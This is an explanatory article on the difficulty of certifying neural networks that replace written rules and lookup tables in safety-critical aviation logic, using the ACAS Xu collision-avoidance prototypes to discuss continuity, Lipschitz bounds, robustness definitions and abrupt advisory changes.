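# Why deep networks that replace human-designed logic are hard to certify for safety-critical decisions

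## From written decision rules to trained networks, and what certification is

Decision logic is the part of a system that turns a description of the situation into an action. In an aircraft's collision-avoidance computer, it takes in the positions and speeds of two aircraft and produces an instruction to climb, descend, turn or carry on. For decades people wrote such logic as explicit rules, and aviation authorities built their approval process around them. A reviewer can read a rule, trace it to the requirement it serves and test each of its branches. Engineers increasingly replace written rules with deep networks, which are mathematical functions built from many layers of weighted sums, with weights that a training procedure sets from examples. Nobody writes the individual decisions of such a network or can read them off its weights. The network can also produce very different outputs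 for two nearly identical inputs, in places that no engineer chose. These properties complicate certification, which is an authority's formal finding that a product meets the applicable safety requirements.

Collision avoidance illustrates the change well because engineers have built the same function as written rules, as a large computer-generated table of scores, and as networks trained to imitate that table. The networks come from research on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and have become a standard test case for methods of checking networks.

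### Written rules: TCAS II

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II, grew out of a series of mid-air collisions. One over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people in 1956, and another over San Diego killed 144 in 1978. After a third over Cerritos, California, in 1986, the US Congress made an onboard system compulsory. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the logic of TCAS II. The paper was written at Lincoln Laboratory, the MIT research centre that helped to design the system.

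The software first extends both flight paths in straight lines and estimates the time until the aircraft are closest and the distance between them at that point. If both are small, it prepares an alert. It then models a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming the pilot reacts after five seconds and accelerates at a quarter of gravity, and picks the direction that gives more separation. Last, it tests several vertical speeds in that direction and picks the gentlest one that still gives enough separation.

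The thresholds are plain numbers in a specification. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, the logic checks whether to issue an avoidance instruction when the other aircraft is roughly 25 seconds from closest approach; between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, the threshold is 35 seconds. A fragment of pseudocode that Kochenderfer and colleagues reproduce compares the present altitude difference and the projected vertical miss distance with the same threshold, and sets a flag if both fall below it. Anyone who can program can follow this fragment, but the full logic is much harder to follow because the designers added many special rules for sensor noise, slow or disobedient pilots, and several intruders at once.

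Readable logic can still be wrong. On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. The Tupolev's crew had a TCAS instruction to climb but followed the air traffic controller's instruction to descend, while the Boeing's crew followed a TCAS instruction to descend. According to the *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European air traffic management organisation EUROCONTROL, the version of TCAS then in use would not reverse an instruction while two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude. Version 7.1 added a rule for reversing instructions in that case, which applies only if at least four seconds remain before closest approach and at least ten have passed since the first instruction.

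So engineers could find the missing case, write a rule for it and check that the rule did what they meant, which is the advantage of written logic. The repair was still slow. EUROCONTROL counts eight more occurrences of the same kind in European airspace in the five years after the collision, and version 7.1 became compulsory there for all larger civil aircraft only in December 2015.

### A computed table: ACAS X

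Kochenderfer and colleagues concluded that patching single cases would not make TCAS robust. From 2009 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funded a successor, ACAS X. Its designers write a probabilistic model of how aircraft and pilots behave and a list of penalties, rather than rules for what to do in each situation. The penalty is very large for a near mid-air collision and small for disturbing the pilots with an alert, reversing an earlier instruction or demanding a steeper climb. A computer then works out which action has the lowest expected penalty in every situation.

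The method, dynamic programming, runs backwards from the moment of a possible collision. The designers first divide the continuous range of situations into a grid of discrete states. At the final moment the costs are obvious, since the aircraft have either collided or missed. One step earlier, the program takes each possible action, looks at the states to which it might lead, averages their costs by likelihood and adds the cost of the action itself. The cheapest action becomes the best choice for that state, and its cost feeds into the step before. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the rule in terms of rewards; written with costs instead, and without the discount factor that they apply to later steps, it is

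Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

where s is the present state, a the action, c its immediate cost and P the probability that state s′ follows. The sum runs over all possible next states, and the minimum over the actions available there. Suppose an alert costs 1 and a collision 1,000. If climbing leaves a 10% chance of collision and doing nothing leaves 50%, climbing scores 101 and doing nothing scores 500.

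The finished product is a lookup table that stores a score for each action in each state. The 2012 version for vertical manoeuvres had as many as 10 million states, took about ten minutes to compute on a single processor thread and filled about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system estimates the situation once a second, looks up the scores and issues the best-scoring action.

People had therefore stopped writing individual decisions before any network was used, but they still had a finite table. They can count its entries and compare any of them with what the optimisation should have produced. Kochenderfer and colleagues stress that they can also give the same table to every manufacturer and later replace it without changing the code.

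In February 2025, the European Union (2025) adopted a regulation that requires larger turbine-powered aeroplanes to carry either the rule-based logic in version 7.1 or ACAS Xa, the table-based variant for crewed aircraft. The requirement does not apply to unmanned aircraft.

### Seven inputs and five advisories

ACAS Xu can advise turns as well as climbs and descents, and the research on networks mostly concerns the turns. The turning logic takes as input seven values that describe an encounter between the "ownship", the aircraft that carries the system, and the "intruder", the other aircraft.

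| Input | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ | Distance from ownship to intruder |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading |
| ψ | Heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading |
| v_own | Speed of the ownship |
| v_int | Speed of the intruder |
| τ | Time until the aircraft lose vertical separation |
| a_prev | Previous advisory |

The output is one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3. The previous advisory is also an input, because alternating between left and right is worse than keeping to one direction.

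The table holds a score for each of five advisories in each of 120 million states, or 600 million numbers in all. It stores all five scores for each state, rather than only the best advisory, because the system has to combine them with other scores. Sensors are imperfect, so the system averages the scores over several possible positions of the intruder. When several intruders are near, it also combines the scores for each one.

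### Networks trained to imitate the table

The table has seven dimensions, and the raw output of the optimisation takes up hundreds of gigabytes. By deleting states in regions where the scores vary smoothly, engineers cut it by a factor of 180, to just over 2 gigabytes. Certified avionics have less memory than that. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, and estimate that a version under 120 megabytes would fit the equipment already in service. Memory has grown since, but not by enough. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, give 512 megabytes for the latest variants of one widely known flight management computer. The network was therefore introduced to avoid certifying new hardware, but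 it created a certification problem of its own.

In the first attempt, *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Julian, Lopez and colleagues trained a single network on the whole table and reduced it to 2.4 megabytes. They also tried a method without learning, which merges parts of the table that repeat or mirror each other. Its most faithful version kept the best advisory in 99.66% of states but needed 813 megabytes, and even the crudest needed 173. In the 2018 paper, Julian and colleagues also tested decision trees, whose branches reviewers could at least have read. Trees of up to 100 megabytes chose a different advisory from the table in more than 6% of states, against about 2% for the far smaller network. If only size and accuracy mattered, these figures gave the engineers good reason to prefer the network.

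Its arithmetic is simple. Values pass through the network in layers of nodes. Each node multiplies every value from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. It then applies a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total alone and turns a negative one into zero. Take a node with weights 2 and 3 and a bias of −0.1. Inputs of 0.5 and −0.2 give 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.3, and the node passes on 0.3. Change the second input to −0.4 and the total is −0.3, so the node passes on zero. For a whole layer, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, write this as

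V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i)

where V_i is the list of values in layer i, W_i the grid of weights and B_i the list of biases. The final layer omits the ReLU step and delivers five numbers, one score per advisory. The lowest wins. (The 2018 paper reverses the sign, so that the highest wins, which makes no difference to the decisions.) If strong left scores 0.10 and weak left 0.12, the advisory is strong left, however narrow the margin.

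The main difficulty in training was that the best and second-best advisories have almost the same score in many states, so a network can copy the scores closely and still choose the wrong advisory. When Julian and colleagues trained their network with the usual measure of error, the squared difference between its scores and the table's, it kept only 72–74% of the table's turning advisories. The share rose to 90–94% when they penalised errors more heavily for making the best advisory look worse or one of the others look better. Across all 120 million states, the network's first choice differed from the table's in 2.07%, or about 2.5 million. That percentage doesn't separate harmless near-ties from states where the turn matters.

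Averaged over 1.5 million simulated encounters, weighted by how likely each one is, the rate of near mid-air collisions fell from 1.55 per 10,000 with the table to 1.27 with the network. The network also issued fewer alerts and reversals. The table treats every situation as if it lay on the nearest grid point, whereas the network interpolates smoothly between points, so it sometimes alerts slightly earlier. Julian and colleagues cautioned that their encounters concentrated on near misses and that networks raise "significant certification concerns".

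The single network also took about 50 times as long as a table lookup. In the 2018 work, Julian and colleagues split the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of τ value and previous advisory, so only one has to run for any given state. Their first set did worse than the table, with 1.85 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters against 1.47. One cause was a penalty in the table that switches on abruptly when the aircraft are still on course for each other, which the networks could not reproduce well. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and applied it afterwards with an explicit formula, which put some hand-written logic back into the system. After one further change to the training, the networks reached 1.45, slightly better than the table, though they reversed their advice more often.

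Katz and colleagues analysed a set of 45 networks of this design. Each network has five inputs and six hidden layers, with 300 ReLU nodes in total. τ and the previous advisory are not inputs because the choice of network already fixes them. Each network has roughly 13,000 weights and biases, and all 45 together take up less than 3 megabytes.

These networks are research prototypes. The standardised ACAS Xu relies on lookup tables, as described in EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), the European edition of a standard written jointly with the American body RTCA. Even that system had no approval for European airspace when EUROCONTROL published its guide in April 2025. The prototypes and the standardised system are easy to confuse. The optimisation behind the standard is dynamic programming, but MGHPCC's *ACAS X*,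 a web page from a Massachusetts computing centre, credits the whole family with "machine learning". Much of the later research replaces the ACAS Xu prototypes with HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, two simplified open-source systems that Julian and Kochenderfer built as notional examples because parts of the ACAS X family were not publicly available. Proofs about any of these networks concern realistic research examples that no airliner depends on.

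### Tasks for which nobody can write the rules

Saving memory is an unusual reason to replace a table with a network, since a larger certified computer could store the table itself. Other tasks have no table and no prospect of a rulebook. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, names perception in poor visibility as a problem that conventional engineering cannot readily solve. A pilot recognises a runway through haze without effort, but nobody has managed to write down, in terms of pixel brightness, what the pilot recognises.

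Road vehicles meet the same obstacle all the time, and networks have replaced much more of the human-designed logic there. In the release notes for version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which reached customers in early 2024, Tesla said that a single network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of explicit C++ code for driving on city streets. The network turns camera images into driving commands, so it took over choosing manoeuvres as well as recognising objects. The line count is Tesla's own, and lines of code are a poor measure of decision logic. Still, Tesla had working hand-written driving logic and chose to discard it. It sold version 12 as driver assistance, which a human at the wheel had to supervise.

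Carmakers in the United States declare that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, so no authority had to approve the replacement beforehand. In aviation, the developer has to convince the authority first.

### How aviation certifies a system

The process starts with assessing what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed or gave a wrong output. For large aeroplanes, American and European regulators sort these effects into five severity classes. Each class has a tolerable failure rate and an assurance level, which defines how rigorously developers must work.

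| Severity | Typical effect | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10,000,000 | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or extra crew workload | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | 1 in 1,000 | D |
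| No safety effect | None | No target | E |

Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from historical records, which suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours for all systems together. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred separate ways to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance equally among them. The target is therefore one failure per billion hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight, for each such failure condition and not for the aircraft as a whole.

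Engineers can estimate a failure rate for a pump or a sensor from wear and service records. Software does not wear out, but a design error in it produces the same wrong output every time the triggering input arrives. Nobody has an accepted way to calculate how often that will happen in a program whose errors are unknown. In aviation, if a software error could contribute to a catastrophe, developers must work to level A, and the authority accepts evidence of careful work in place of a measured error rate.

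Two documents organise that work. ARP4754, from the engineering society SAE, covers the aircraft and its systems. Developers use it to define what each function must do, assess what its failure would cause, and assign assurance levels to the parts. DO-178C, from RTCA, covers the software. Under it, developers refine the system's requirements into detailed software requirements, write code to meet them, and trace every requirement to code and tests and every piece of code back to a requirement. Level A has 71 objectives, compared with 26 for Level D, and someone other than the author must check many of the Level A objectives.

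A TCAS rule fits this scheme. The requirement to consider an instruction at 25 seconds becomes a comparison in the code, which a tester can check at 24 and 26 seconds. An ACAS X table takes more argument, but its code is short and it has a finite number of entries. A network's requirements can't be traced to its parts in this way. Bezzecchi and colleagues observe that the existing standards assume explicitly specified behaviour, whereas a network's behaviour emerges from its training data, and that people cannot interpret its weights well enough to link them to requirements. No single one of the 13,000 numbers in an ACAS Xu network implements "turn right if the intruder comes from the left". Code review and the usual measures of how thoroughly tests have exercised the code are also less useful for a network.

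Developers have made some progress towards certifying networks for low-stakes functions. Collins Aerospace built a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the company agreed with the FAA on how to show that the network complies. Collins chose the function for its low criticality, which is level D, and the pilot can ignore the suggested altitude. A collision-avoidance network would have far less room for error because, as Christensen and colleagues point out, a wrong advisory could send the aircraft towards the intruder.

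## What it means for similar inputs to give very different outputs

Each ACAS Xu prototype network produces five scores, and the system then picks the advisory with the lowest one. A slight change of input affects the scores and the advisory differently. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues altered the pixels of photographs almost invisibly and found that image-recognition networks then misclassified them. They described the mappings that networks learn as "fairly discontinuous to a significant extent". That description is wrong for the scores, which are continuous in the mathematical sense. It is true of the final decision, but also of any other logic that chooses between two actions.

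### Continuous scores and a discontinuous choice

A function f is continuous at an input x if its output stays within any tolerance, however small, for all inputs close enough to x:

for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that ‖x′ − x‖ < δ implies ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

The double bars stand for the size of a difference. Weighted sums and the ReLU step are both continuous, since ReLU's graph has a corner at zero but no gap and a weighted sum's graph has no gaps either. Feeding one continuous function into another always gives a continuous function, so every score of a ReLU network is continuous, however many layers the network has.

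A small change in input can change the decision abruptly because the last step only compares the scores and picks the action with the lowest one. Suppose a network takes a single input x between 0 and 1 and gives a score of x for turning left and 1 − x for turning right. At x = 0.499, the scores are 0.499 for left and 0.501 for right, so the network advises turning left. At x = 0.501, each score has changed by only 0.002, but the score for right is now lower, so the network advises turning right.

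Training cannot remove this kind of break. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with limited steepness, points out that a classifier is discontinuous unless it puts every input in the same class. When researchers call a classifier continuous or smooth, they mean that its scores are.

### How steep a continuous score can be

Continuity still allows a score to change very fast. Two ReLU nodes are enough to build this function:

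f(x) = ReLU(1000(x − 0.5)) − ReLU(1000(x − 0.5) − 1)

| x | First term | Second term | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5005 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.501 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 99 | 1 |

The function is continuous everywhere, yet it climbs from 0 to 1 between x = 0.500 and x = 0.501. On a graph 10 centimetres wide, the climb would take up a tenth of a millimetre and look like a vertical jump. It is effectively a jump for an engineer whose sensor is accurate to two decimal places, because the sensor can't reliably distinguish 0.500 from 0.501.

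The Lipschitz constant measures this steepness. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change that a function can show. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, define it through an inequality, and the constant is the smallest L that satisfies it:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′

The steep function above has a constant of 1,000, while the scores x and 1 − x have a constant of 1. Every network built only from weighted sums and ReLU steps has a finite constant. But Brau and colleagues note that the attention layers in language models have no finite constant, because they can become steeper without limit as their inputs grow.

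With several inputs, the constant depends on how one measures the size of a change. If one input moves by 3 and another by 4, the size of the change is 4 under the maximum norm, which counts only the larger movement, and 5 under the Euclidean norm, which is straight-line distance.

A low constant is not good in itself. AVSI's *Final Report AFE 87* (2020), by an aerospace research group whose members included Airbus, Boeing and the FAA, points out that a function with no sensitivity would ignore its inputs. Developers need a function steep enough to produce the behaviour they want, and they have to understand the task to judge how steep that is.

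### Decision boundaries and robustness

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the chosen action switches from one to another. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) defines it separately for each pair of classes and then joins the pieces. In the notation used here, the joined set is

B = {x : for every ε > 0 there is an x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ < ε and D(x′) ≠ D(x)}

In the left-right example, the boundary is the single point x = 0.5. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so its boundary normally consists of four-dimensional surfaces that divide the space of encounters into regions, each with its own advisory.

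Local robustness means that a given input lies at a safe distance from this boundary. A network is locally robust at x, for a stated distance δ, if

D(x′) = D(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ

Katz and colleagues use this definition with the maximum norm, so every input variable may change by up to δ at the same time. In the left-right example, the decision at x = 0.4 is robust for any δ below 0.1, while the decision at x = 0.49 is robust only for δ below 0.01. Both decisions may be correct, but requiring robustness up to a distance of 0.05 at every point would reject the second only because it is near a point where the advisory has to change. Katz and colleagues therefore expect engineers to set acceptable distances separately for different input points.

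No useful network can keep its decision unchanged within some fixed distance δ of every input. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves this for any classifier on real-valued inputs. Suppose two inputs get different decisions. We can move from one to the other in steps no longer than δ, and at least one step must change the decision, however small δ is, because otherwise both inputs would get the same one.

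Researchers have therefore looked for a weaker definition of global robustness. Katz and colleagues apply the requirement to the scores, so that whenever two inputs lie within δ of each other, no score may differ by more than ε. A network can satisfy this everywhere, but its advisory can still reverse, as in the left-right example, which meets the requirement with δ and ε both at 0.002.

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) instead lets the network withhold its decision. Two inputs within ε of each other must then never receive different actions, though one or both may receive none. For ε = 0.02, the left-right network could withhold its decision between 0.49 and 0.51. That makes sense for sorting photographs, but an aircraft needs an instruction there too. Some other logic would have to supply it, and the combined system would again have a boundary somewhere.

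*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) checks only inputs at which the network's confidence in its choice exceeds a threshold, and looks for the lowest threshold at which the robustness property holds. This excludes inputs near the decision boundary, which may be the ones that matter in collision avoidance. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) finds that such proposals share no agreed definition of global robustness, so a claim that a network is "globally robust" means little unless the definition is known.

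### A guarantee from the gap between scores

The Lipschitz constant and the scores together give a distance within which the decision cannot change. Let g be the gap between the winning score and the runner-up, and suppose that no score changes by more than L per unit of input. If the input moves a distance d, the winning score can rise by at most L·d, and any rival score can fall by at most L·d. The gap therefore shrinks by at most 2L·d. The same action still wins as long as

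d < g / (2L)

In the left-right example at x = 0.4, the scores are 0.4 and 0.6, so the gap is 0.2. With L = 1, the formula gives a safe distance of 0.1, which is exactly the distance to the true boundary at 0.5.

A wide gap between the scores doesn't show that a decision is stable if L is unknown. Suppose the score for left is the steep function f and the score for right is a constant 0.5. At x = 0.500, left wins by 0.5, a much wider gap than before, yet the advisory flips at x = 0.5005. The formula gives a distance of 0.5 / 2,000 = 0.00025, half the true distance, because it allows for both scores moving against the decision and here only one moves.

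For the maximum norm, *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves that the factor of 2 is the best possible if we know only the Lipschitz constant and the gap. Knowing more about the network can give a better bound. For example, if the scores were x and x + 0.2, they would rise and fall together and the decision would never change, but the formula would still guarantee this only for input changes below 0.1. Leino and colleagues avoid this problem by bounding how fast the difference between two scores changes, and in this example the difference is always 0.2.

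The derivation also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round at every step. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses this problem and describes a second one. Programs can only approximate the quantities used to calculate L, and some methods approach the true value from below. If a program using such a method stops too early, L is too small and the guaranteed distance is too large.

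### Why the easy bound is loose

In a toy example anyone can read L off the formula. For a trained network, computing it exactly is NP-hard, as *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2019) notes, which means that no known method is fast on every network. Engineers can calculate an upper limit much more easily. Each layer has a norm, the largest factor by which its weighted sums can stretch a change in their input. The ReLU step never stretches anything. The factors multiply from layer to layer, so

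L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖Wₙ‖

An ACAS Xu network has seven sets of weights, for six hidden layers and the output. If each had a norm of 3, the bound on the network's Lipschitz constant would be 3⁷ = 2,187. For a gap of 0.02 between the best two scores, the guaranteed distance would be 0.02 / (2 × 2,187), or about 0.0000046. If one unit of input stood for the system's whole working range of 60,760 feet, the guarantee would cover a shift of about three inches in the intruder's distance. If the true constant were 10, using it instead of the bound would extend the guarantee to about 61 feet.

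The product is loose because it is calculated as if the direction one layer stretches most were also the direction the next layer stretches most. For example, one layer might multiply one value by 3 and a second value by 1/3, and the next layer might do the reverse. Each layer has a norm of 3, so the product is 9. But together they leave positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, so the true constant is 1. Seven layers offer many more chances for stretching and shrinking to cancel out.

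Better methods keep track of how much each node can still influence the output. In a worked example in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024), the plain product is 5 × 2 = 10. The second layer makes less use of one node in the first layer, so counting that node at half weight lowers the first factor from 5 to 3 and the product to 6. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) also finds a lower bound on the constant by measuring the slope at a finite sample of inputs and taking the steepest. A sample can easily miss the steepest place, which in the function f occupies a thousandth of the input range.

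A large product therefore means only that this method cannot rule out that the network is steep. A constant for the whole input space also describes individual regions poorly. The function f has a global constant of 1,000 but is flat between x = 0.2 and x = 0.4. Leino and colleagues point out that local constants are never larger than the global one and are often more informative, but a program has to calculate them again for each new input.

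### Four reasons for an abrupt change

An abrupt output change is a large difference in output between two inputs that are similar for the purpose at hand. It can come from a necessary switch between actions, a score that changes steeply with the input, a decision region in the wrong place, or a jump in how the input is encoded. An observer who sees only that the advisory changed cannot tell which of these caused it.

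In the left-right example, the system must change its advisory somewhere. The two scores change gradually as they cross at x = 0.5 and are almost equal on both sides. If they are accurate, either action is about as good as the other near the boundary, and moving the boundary a little would do almost no harm.

When a score is steep, a tiny change in the input can move the network's estimate of an action from excellent to terrible, as in the function f. Whether that is a fault depends on the task. The 2018 networks had trouble reproducing the table's abrupt penalty because their scores could not change steeply enough. Steepness is a fault when the situation in the air does not change comparably at that point.

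A decision region can also be in the wrong place even when every score changes gradually. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) distinguishes the network's boundary from the ground-truth boundary, where the correct answer changes. Suppose the correct advisory changes from left to right at x = 0.5, but the network's boundary is at 0.6. At x = 0.55 the network's advisory is wrong, and it stays wrong if x changes by less than 0.05. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness guarantees establish that a decision is stable, not that it is correct.

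The misplaced region may also be an island, such as a patch of "strong right" surrounded by "strong left". The margin guarantee means that if an action leads by a gap g at some input, no island can be closer to that input than g / (2L). A small island in the middle of a region with wide gaps therefore requires steep scores. Where the best two scores are nearly equal, as in many ACAS Xu states, an island can form even if the scores are almost flat.

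The remaining cause is the way the situation is encoded as numbers, before it reaches the network. Bearings of 179.9° and −179.9° both place the intruder almost directly behind the ownship, in directions only 0.2° apart, but the numbers differ by 359.8. Even if the network's scores vary continuously with the number, the two bearings can get unrelated scores because they are at opposite ends of the input range.

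Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found an example in a simulation with perfect sensors and an intruder flying straight. In one second, the bearing input jumped from −179.29° to 179.39°, although the actual bearing changed by only 1.32°. The advisory switched from weak left to strong right. Sixteen seconds later the aircraft were 471 feet apart, within the 500 feet that defines a near mid-air collision. Bak and Tran call the jump in the input the likely cause.

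They may well be right, but directly behind is also where left and right are mirror images, so a necessary switch could lie there. To separate the two explanations, one could give the network the same situation twice, writing the bearing first as 180° and then as −180°. Any difference in the scores would have to come from the encoding.

Describing a direction in the plane by its cosine and sine instead of its angle removes the jump, and Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2018) recommend this encoding in *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks*. The two bearings then become (−0.999998, 0.0017) and (−0.999998, −0.0017), which are only 0.0035 apart. HorizontalCAS, the simplified open-source system, avoids the jump in bearing by taking the intruder's position as two coordinates. For rotations in three dimensions, Zhou and colleagues prove that no encoding with four or fewer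 numbers is continuous, which rules out the usual sets of three angles. When they tested how well networks reproduced rotations, discontinuous encodings led to average errors up to 6 to 14 times as large as those from continuous ones.

Dividing the job among 45 networks creates a similar jump. Each network is continuous in its inputs, but the system picks one by rounding τ, the time until vertical separation is lost, to one of nine values. In another of Bak and Tran's simulated encounters, the advisory changed from "clear of conflict" to "weak right" when τ fell from 71 to 70 seconds. In that same second, the system switched from the network for 80 seconds to the one for 60. The distance between the aircraft also shrank by about 1,550 feet, so the switch may not have caused the change in advisory. But a proof that each network is continuous would not cover switches between networks.

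### What should count as similar

All these definitions rely on a distance between inputs, but there is no mathematical rule for choosing the right one. Feet, radians and feet per second have no common unit, so engineers must scale them before a single δ can apply to all, and the scales they choose determine which encounters count as neighbours.

For a collision-avoidance system, sensor error is the most practical standard for judging which inputs are similar. If the sensors cannot tell two situations apart, the system may receive either description of the same encounter. If the advisories for those descriptions differ greatly, noise would determine which one the system gives. The distance within which inputs count as similar therefore varies with the input and the conditions. Small errors are also more likely than large ones, but local robustness treats every input within δ alike.

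Whether two inputs count as similar can depend on whether the difference is measured in the input's own units or in physical distance. An error of 1° in bearing moves the apparent position of an intruder by about 1,050 feet at a range of 60,000 feet, but by only 9 feet at a range of 500 feet. A fixed tolerance in degrees is therefore much stricter at short range. Even two aircraft at almost the same point are not in similar situations if one is approaching and the other is flying away, so the comparison must also include speeds and headings.

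For images, researchers usually count two pictures as similar if a person would see no difference between them. The norms they calculate with only roughly approximate this. Suppose a picture has a million pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. Changing every pixel by 0.01 gives a change with a maximum norm of 0.01 and a Euclidean norm of 10, while turning a single black pixel white gives a change of 1 in both norms. The first change is a hundred times smaller than the second in the maximum norm and ten times larger in the Euclidean norm, though a person might notice neither. Shifting the whole picture sideways by one pixel can produce a large change in both norms and still look the same. Human perception is also an odd standard for radar or a list of seven numbers, which nobody looks at in that form.

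Researchers also disagree about whether to count changes that only an adversary would choose. AVSI argues that the source of a variation is largely irrelevant, because a system that is too sensitive is unsafe whether an attacker or the weather changes its input. Brau and colleagues observe that small harmful changes take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance. Both can be right, and certification depends on how rarely such changes occur. A network that runs once a second makes 3,600 decisions an hour. If its input fell in a bad region once in 100 million decisions, that would happen about once every 28,000 hours of operation. Most wrong advisories would not end in a collision, but this is still far more often than once in a billion hours, so the rarity of such regions is no reason to ignore them. However, finding one bad input does not show that a system exceeds its permitted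 failure rate.

### Not randomness, chaos or poor accuracy

A trained network with fixed weights gives the same scores each time it receives the same input, apart from possible rounding differences between computers. AVSI's report refers in passing to "non-deterministic machine learning systems", which is misleading for such networks, the only kind AVSI expects in the first commercial aviation uses. Repeating a test with an identical input therefore reveals nothing new, and the result may be a poor guide to the network's output for a similar input.

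Chaos is sensitivity that builds up over time. If each step of a process doubles a small difference, a difference of one millionth grows to about one after 20 steps, though no single step is steep. A network's output can change abruptly in a single evaluation. When the network steers an aircraft, abrupt changes and chaos can interact, because one different advisory leads to a different position and then to further different advisories. This interaction is a property of the closed loop, which includes both the decision logic and the vehicle it steers.

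Robustness is also separate from average accuracy. A network that always advised "clear of conflict" would be perfectly robust and correct for most of a flight, but it would never prevent a collision. Szegedy and colleagues tested a small network that was accurate but not robust. It classified handwritten digits and got only 1.64% of new ones wrong. They searched for the most harmful changes to its training images. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changes averaging 0.058 per pixel were enough to make the network misclassify every image. Random noise of 0.1, though larger, caused no errors on the same images, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5%.

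## Correct decisions also change abruptly, and so does written code

Abrupt output changes are a poor reason to reject networks if already certified systems show them too. Some correct decisions have to change abruptly, whatever kind of logic makes them, and ordinary software is full of such changes. The case against networks therefore has to rest on something more specific than abrupt changes.

### Why a blend of left and right fails

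Suppose an intruder approaches from dead ahead at the same altitude and holds its course. The ownship can avoid it by turning left or by turning right, but the average of the two turns is no turn at all, which leads straight into the intruder. An engineer might still hope to avoid a jump by letting the turn change gradually with the intruder's position. The intermediate value theorem rules this out, because a continuous quantity cannot go from negative to positive without passing through zero. The argument has four steps:

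1. Let x be the distance in feet by which the intruder's path lies to the right of the ownship's, and s(x) the distance by which the logic shifts the ownship to the right before the two pass. The ownship then passes p(x) = s(x) − x feet to the right of the intruder.
2. If the intruder is far to the right, at x = 2,000, any sensible logic keeps the ownship to the left of it, so p is negative. At x = −2,000, p is positive for the same reason.
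3. If s is continuous, p is continuous too.
4. So p must be zero for some x between −2,000 and 2,000, and there the aircraft collide.

Making the logic steeper narrows the range of dangerous encounters but does not eliminate it. Suppose the logic shifts the ownship away from the intruder's side by k feet for every foot between the two paths, up to a maximum of 1,000 feet. Until the shift reaches its maximum, the aircraft pass (k + 1) times as far apart as their original paths. They come within 500 feet, the distance that defines a near mid-air collision, whenever the original paths are less than 500 / (k + 1) feet apart.

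| Shift per foot between the paths (k) | Paths that lead to a near mid-air collision |
|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 250 feet apart |
| 10 | Less than 45 feet apart |
| 100 | Less than 5 feet apart |
| Jump from full left to full right | None |

With a jump, the ownship always moves the full 1,000 feet to one side and passes at least that far away. The discontinuity makes the logic safe in this encounter, and a network that smoothed it out would be dangerous.

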